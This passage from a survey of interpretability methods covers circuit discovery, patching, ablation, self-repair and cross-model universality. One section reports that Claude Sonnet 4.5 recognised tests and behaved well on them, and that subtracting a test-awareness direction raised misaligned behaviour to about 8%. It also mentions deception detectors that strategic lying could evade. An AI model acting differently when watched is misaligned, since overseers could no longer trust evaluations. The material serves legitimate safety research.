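Copying a sequence only requires repeating it, whether its words are rare or common, so a model has no obvious reason to copy the two kinds differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues used copying to test for non-unique circuits in real language models, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to supply the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on how often they appear in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

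The table compares these circuits. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right word.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
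| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The evidence does not clearly show that the models have separate circuits for rare and common words. Some structural differences suggest that they do. Circuits from different frequency bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words are also bigger. But the difference between bands is tiny compared with the difference between repeated runs. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band share only 38.5% of their combined edges. The circuits also work almost as well on other conditions as on their own.

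Low overlap between two models' circuits is weak evidence that the models work differently, unless the overlap is clearly lower than it is between repeated runs on one model.

### The shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues next looked for edges that the circuits share. Those that appear in all five conditions form a strict core, which includes most of the attention heads known to copy repeated text. Alone, this core recovers 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The shared edges are thus enough for the task if "shared" means present in most conditions rather than all.

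The researchers also added each band's own edges to the strict core and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 81 to 97%. This result may be weaker than it looks, because the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits. That suggests the added edges include some that several bands share, which would raise accuracy on other bands too.

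Another test did not depend on the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's target. In models above 70 million parameters, this worked at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, these figures come from layers near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swaps show that the models store the result in a common form, but provide less evidence about how the models reached it.

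### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The copying circuits also show how much easier a test becomes when it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and ACDC selects three of those connections. An edge-level test keeps those three and corrupts the other 97, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

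The strict core scored 22 percentage points higher on the source-level test than on the edge-level test in the smallest model, and 85 points higher in the largest. A source-level test can therefore make a very incomplete set of edges look almost faithful. It also hides that many different sets of edges work, because it restores most of the connections where they differ.

### A control with two real mechanisms

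The frequency bands would also have looked interchangeable if the method were unable to detect different mechanisms. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small Transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

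In these six models, the usual procedure did find two mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. The overlap between circuits for different rules was 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a clear separation, but the researchers built this one deliberately and note that competing mechanisms in a pretrained model may be harder to find.

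A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results across frequency bands. Circuits transferred well between bands in all five models, and only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 percentage points) for circuits tested on their own band. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, as they had been in the copying task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

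The study covers one model family, two simple tasks and one way of varying the input. It could miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and it cannot detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component. It also does not establish why the circuits vary. ACDC may be unstable, several small subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may have several independent ways of computing the answer. The evidence directly supports the first two explanations and is compatible with the third.

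### A proposal to state the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions under which their evidence supports their explanation. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." For example, to conclude from a high faithfulness score that a circuit is the mechanism, researchers must assume that the circuit includes every relevant route, that patching does not activate normally dormant routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Researchers who base claims on SAE features must assume that the features are the model's own units, and those who rely on IIA must assume that their search did not find a spurious alignment.

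Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
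5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

They audited ten papers to show that this is not yet normal practice. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The two that kept the score separate from the assumptions were critiques of existing methods.

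The audit is weak evidence about the field, since Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which could hardly show whether a paper had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

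Lin and Liu's example shows that a paper can test an assumption without labelling it. They criticise *Interpretability in the Wild* for never engaging with the possibility of parallel routes in the indirect-object circuit. This seems too harsh, because the paper reported both the backup heads and the circuit's poor completeness. A list of assumptions would still have helped readers connect those results to the causal claim. Lin and Liu concede that such lists could turn into boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. Listing assumptions also doesn't rule out rival explanations, though it helps other researchers see where to look for them.

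### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only needs to help people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) applies a similar view to research strategy. Neel Nanda's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and it now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by having researchers predict that removing a certain direction will stop a model from refusing requests. The team judges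 such work by whether the prediction comes true, and it thinks a very incomplete explanation is often enough.

The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about how the model recognises tests.

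The example is a success for control, but interpreting the 8% still depends on identifiability. The auditors wanted to know how often the model would misbehave if it did not recognise the test. Subtracting the direction may have revealed that rate, or the direction may have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the bad behaviour. Both explanations fit the 8%, but they imply different rates in ordinary use. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility in a footnote and considers it unlikely but important to check.

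Joshi and colleagues state this objection in general terms. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. In identifiability terms, these tests shrink the equivalence class, so the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest.

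Google DeepMind disagrees with Joshi and colleagues about how much theory can help in advance. Both discuss probes built on SAE features, which many researchers had hoped would work better on unfamiliar data but which mostly did not. Google DeepMind regards this result as a success for proxy tasks, because the team learned more from them than from months of improving reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues regard it as a failure of identification, since the training data did not determine which features should carry over. They argue that a theory of identifiability can predict this kind of failure. For example, one method provably recovers concepts that vary separately in its training data, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. A researcher who knows this can check the data before relying on the result.

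Such guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and those can be hard to verify for a large language model. Many uses also don't require a full guarantee. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate any linear remixing of the features, because the two classes remain separable. Steering requires the right subspace but not the individual directions within it, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying each feature separately.

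## Whether an intervention shows how the model normally works

Patching, ablation and interchange interventions measure what a network does after a researcher has altered it. An accurate measurement can still misrepresent how the unaltered network works. The intervention may create activations that the model never produces by itself, later components may compensate for the change, or the effect may depend on what other components are doing.

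### Swaps that leave the natural range

Two ordinary activations can combine into one that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Suppose two activations lie on the edge, at $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate from the first activation into the second gives $c + (r, r)$, which lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41r$. Grant and colleagues prove that for any convex shape (one with no dents or holes), some swap of coordinates gives a point outside the shape, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

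Replacing a component's whole activation avoids this problem inside the component, but the new activation can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the network, which is processing a different prompt.

Grant and colleagues tested whether three intervention methods cause such divergence in language models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations, the second replaces an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to become another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence does not make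 the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is often harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If a weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the change doesn't affect the layer's output. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect them, even if 5 never occurs in that context.

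It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network assigns an activation $h$ to class A if any of these three units is positive, and otherwise to class B:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

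Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
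| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but the first success depends entirely on $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on. That success therefore doesn't confirm that the researcher has found how the network recognises class A.

A hidden pathway can also affect the output in contexts that the experiment doesn't cover. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing context to the network. When that number is below 0.75, the first shifted activation gives class A as intended. At 0.9, the same activation gives class C, although no natural activation does so in that context. Finding every such case would require testing every context.

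Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that a matrix maps to zero is harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but may matter for a claim about how individual weights produce that output.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

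Here $\hat h$ is the activation after the swap, and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the average of natural activations with the variable values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On synthetic data, a version that covers only the causally relevant directions cut divergence along them from 0.032 to 0.007, and alignments trained with it transferred better to unfamiliar classes.

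However, an activation can be close to an average without being natural. In the example above, the average of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 at that point, so the network assigns it to class B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence may not remove hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

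The software library *reward-lens* measures how far a patched activation lies from those on clean data. As a rule of thumb, it labels a distant activation harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. The label is useful as a warning, but a large effect can also come from the normal mechanism, and an effect that is small in the tested context may be large in another.

### The dispute over dormant subspaces

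*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an influential example of a hidden pathway. Its toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

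Now suppose the researcher patches from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value would give the same output, but this patch left that value unchanged. The output changed because the disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction used that difference to change the dormant value, which affects the output.

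Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used DAS to find two directions that represent which name came first, one in an MLP block that the original circuit analysis had found unimportant and the other in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much patching them reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

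| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction, disconnected part removed | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The block's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, but its output matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so many directions in the layer are disconnected from the output. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole block did not reduce the logit difference. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence that the trained block represents name order.

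Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that even good explanations can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. Part of it lies among the directions that don't affect the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 changes nothing. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, and only 20% of the original effect remains.

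The 20% figure depends on leaving the rest of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has a single output and both directions reduce to the same direction. So the 20% figure is not a robust objection, but Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden values swaps the two directions.

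Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues also found similar directions for factual recall, training each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues respond that such a direction may just encode "return the other answer" and would probably not work for other facts.

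The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. In their own replication, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name order. The most convincing part of the original case is the comparison with intervening on the whole activation. If intervening on part of a component has a large effect and intervening on all of it has none, either the part is normally dormant or the rest normally cancels its effect. In both cases, the component as a whole does not normally pass on the signal.

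### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner plays. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer had a smaller total effect on the output than the layer's direct effect, even though removal eliminates the layer's own contribution and may disrupt later layers.

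When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributes 1.0 directly, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.3. Earlier work on the indirect-object circuit had suggested that models learn such backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

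Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes nearly all of this, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

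Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. The repair was usually incomplete, but sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. A single correction factor for ablation results would therefore not work.

Some of the repair happens without any other component taking over. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after ablation,

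$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

for a head with nothing but normalisation after it. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ of −0.5, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's effect. On average, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard this as only a rough guide.

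Another source is "anti-erasure". Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but not always the same ones. In one case, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

Corrections of this kind also occur without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution caused the next layer to adjust its correction to match. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but does have backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair. Ablation results from GPT-2,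 the usual test model, may therefore be a poor guide to other families.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may be less specialised than their name implies. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names themselves. Perhaps several heads can do the task, and the earliest one does it and signals that it is done. If so, ablating the first head would cause the next one to do the task. There is some evidence for this. For example, some heads contribute less after researchers add the heads' own output to their input. But previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

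Incomplete repair is manageable in circuit discovery because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when ablation underestimates their importance. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, especially if some have more backup than others. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which distorts the size of the residual stream most, and suggest freezing the normalisation factor or patching individual paths.

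A gap between a component's direct and total effects can have causes other than self-repair. In two models that score answers, *reward-lens* found that components' direct contributions did not predict their patching effects, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 on a few pairs of answers. The paper attributes this to redundant paths, but early layers can have large effects because later layers depend on them. In one of the models, the last MLP block made the largest direct contribution, yet patching the late MLP blocks had almost no effect. Only the final normalisation comes after the last block, so no later component could have replaced its contribution.

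### Effects that depend on other components

Self-repair makes a component's effect depend on what later components do, but the effect may also depend on what earlier components do. Suppose patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally cannot determine whether B would have the same effect after a change to an earlier head A.

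Let $a$ and $b$ summarise the outputs of the two heads, both 0 in the clean run. When a researcher patches A, head B recomputes its output from A's, here as $b = a$. Two possible mechanisms for the final output are

$$y_1 = a + b, \qquad y_2 = a + b + a(b - a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
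| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term $a(b - a)$ is zero whenever the researcher patches only one head, because patching A makes $b = a$ and patching B leaves $a = 0$. Patching one head at a time therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, however much data the researcher collects. But once A has changed, moving $b$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2 under the first mechanism and by 4 under the second.

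Single-site patching leaves more possibilities undetermined as the number of components grows. Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree three or less and each head responds linearly to earlier ones, as B does here. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching determines only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30.0% of the possibilities undetermined. With five heads, it determines 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4%. These results are exact only for idealised connections. If the connection between two heads includes a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go completely undetected, and with a softmax none can.

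In real models, the data are more scattered, and single-site patching gives weak evidence of interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used the recorded activations to work out which interaction single-site patching should be worst at detecting. In 171 runs, patching both sites together would make that interaction over ten times more visible, in mean square. This result concerns what the experiments could detect, so it does not establish that the models contain such interactions.

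To measure the interaction itself, the researcher has to run the last two interventions in the table. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output with A set to $u$ and B set to $v$, where 0 stands for the clean activation. The test is

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

If B's effect is the same before and after the change to A, $T$ is zero. In the table, $T$ is $3 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 0$ for the first mechanism and $4 - 0 - 2 + 0 = 2$ for the second. $T$ also detects the dependence in the two earlier toy networks, where it is −1 if either component is enough and 1 if both are needed.

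Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers in the indirect-object circuit, with reassuring results. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across the tested combinations. The largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4%. A replication with 24 new prompts stayed within both preregistered limits on the size of the interaction for all eight sentence templates.

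Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive. Most of the interactions in that comparison were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical error. The test also sets the name mover's output directly, so it leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads act in this circuit, which is to change where the name movers attend and therefore which name they copy.

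## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds that the second attention head in layer 4 of a language model links adjectives to their nouns. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott uses a case like this to ask what such a finding implies about other models. Taken literally, it implies nothing about them, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If the developers retrained the same model from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect the second head to link adjectives to nouns again.

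Two Transformers that differ only in the order of the attention heads within each layer produce the same logits, because an attention module adds up the outputs of its heads. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 possible orderings. Comparing heads by number would wrongly find different mechanisms in these models, so any criterion for a shared mechanism has to allow some relabelling. It is harder to decide which other transformations to allow. Most researchers also accept rotations of the activation space, but the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a reason not to accept every possible map.

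### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a border between coarse and fine patterns, in several vision architectures and in models trained on different image datasets.

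They also wrote that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features, show that those features and not merely correlated ones recur in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights connecting them. Finding neurons in two models that respond to the same pictures is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

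Olah and colleagues think circuit research doesn't depend on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models learn similar features and circuits, but that its truth affects what kind of research makes sense. If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these don't change every year. In an intermediate case, some lessons might carry over between models while others do not.

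Calling mechanisms in two models "analogous" leaves unclear what they share. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have rarely specified whether they mean similar features, similar roles for neurons, similar circuits or a shared algorithm. Claims also differ in which models they cover. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) distinguish universality across training runs, model sizes, architectures, and languages or kinds of data.

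### Six claims that need different evidence

At least six claims go by the name of a shared mechanism:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Matching outputs on a stated set of inputs | Everything inside the models |
| Similar geometry | The same inputs lying close together or far apart in both activation spaces | Whether later layers use this arrangement |
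| Matching features | Features that track the same property in both models | Whether the features affect the output |
| Components in matching roles | Interventions on the components with the same effects, and similar connections to other components | What the components compute together |
| Same algorithm | High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one algorithm in both models, using equally simple alignment maps | Which components do the work, and whether a rival algorithm fits as well |
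| Transferable intervention | A change worked out in one model that has the predicted effect in the other | Whether either model normally uses that route |

Few of these claims imply one another. If two models accurately implement the same algorithm, they behave the same on the inputs it covers, but two models that behave the same may use different algorithms. Two models can also have a matching feature, or a high similarity score for a whole layer, even if only one of them uses the information represented there.

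Two models can carry out the same algorithm with different parts. Wang and colleagues found that a Mamba model continues repeated text using circuits that resemble a Transformer's, even though Mamba has no attention heads. How similar two models look also depends on which units are compared. When the researchers compared that Mamba model with Pythia-160M, almost no neurons matched, but many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did.

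The results of transferring an intervention between models are hard to interpret, even though this seems like the most demanding test. The two models have different coordinates, so the researcher needs a map from one activation space to the other. If the transfer fails, the cause may be a poor map rather than a difference in mechanism. If it succeeds, the map may have done part of the computation or activated a normally dormant pathway.

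### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows the difference between several of these claims. It is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that networks can learn two different algorithms for the task.

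Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The clock algorithm then adds the two angles, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. This requires multiplying numbers that come from $a$ by numbers that come from $b$, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

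$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa + \cos wb,\; \sin wa + \sin wb\big) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the answer. Doubling its angle gives the answer, and a network can do this approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. An MLP block computes absolute values easily. The two algorithms give the candidate answer $c$ these logits:

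$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both are highest when $c$ is the right answer, but the pizza logit also depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the right answer gets these logits:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 | Near the rim, at 15° |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 | Near the centre, at 15° |
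| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 | At the centre |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 | 0 | At the centre |

The pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the last two sums, because numbers on opposite sides of the circle always have the centre as their midpoint. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

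Zhong and colleagues compared a network with attention fixed to be uniform with one with ordinary attention. Both got every sum right. They then cut the learned number vectors down to a single circle. In the uniform-attention network, accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between $a$ and $b$, as expected from the pizza algorithm, while in the other network it did not depend on the distance. For each of the three main circles in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

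Another test compares how small changes to each of the two vectors affect the output. In the pizza algorithm the effects are the same, because it begins by adding the vectors. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 in the uniform-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. When the researchers gradually changed attention from uniform to ordinary, networks shifted from pizza to clock, and wider networks shifted later. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

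According to these results, two networks can have the same behaviour and similar geometry in their number vectors without using the same algorithm. The geometry also varied, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, met their strict criterion for circular number vectors. The others had arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

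### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are a counterexample to universality. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, remainders can pin down a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with waves of different frequencies:

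$$h(c) = \sum_{f} \cos\frac{2\pi f (c - a - b)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. Each frequency $f$ favours a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and only the right answer gets the highest score from all of them. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a queue or a linked list. In many of the networks they trained, they could replace the neurons' values with fitted waves without any loss of accuracy.

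Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs naturally. They downloaded the pizza and clock networks from the earlier study and examined the inputs to neurons tuned to the same frequency. If the clock network had already added the angles, these inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as adding two points on a circle would produce, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. The two designs were also close on statistics from 703 trained networks of each.

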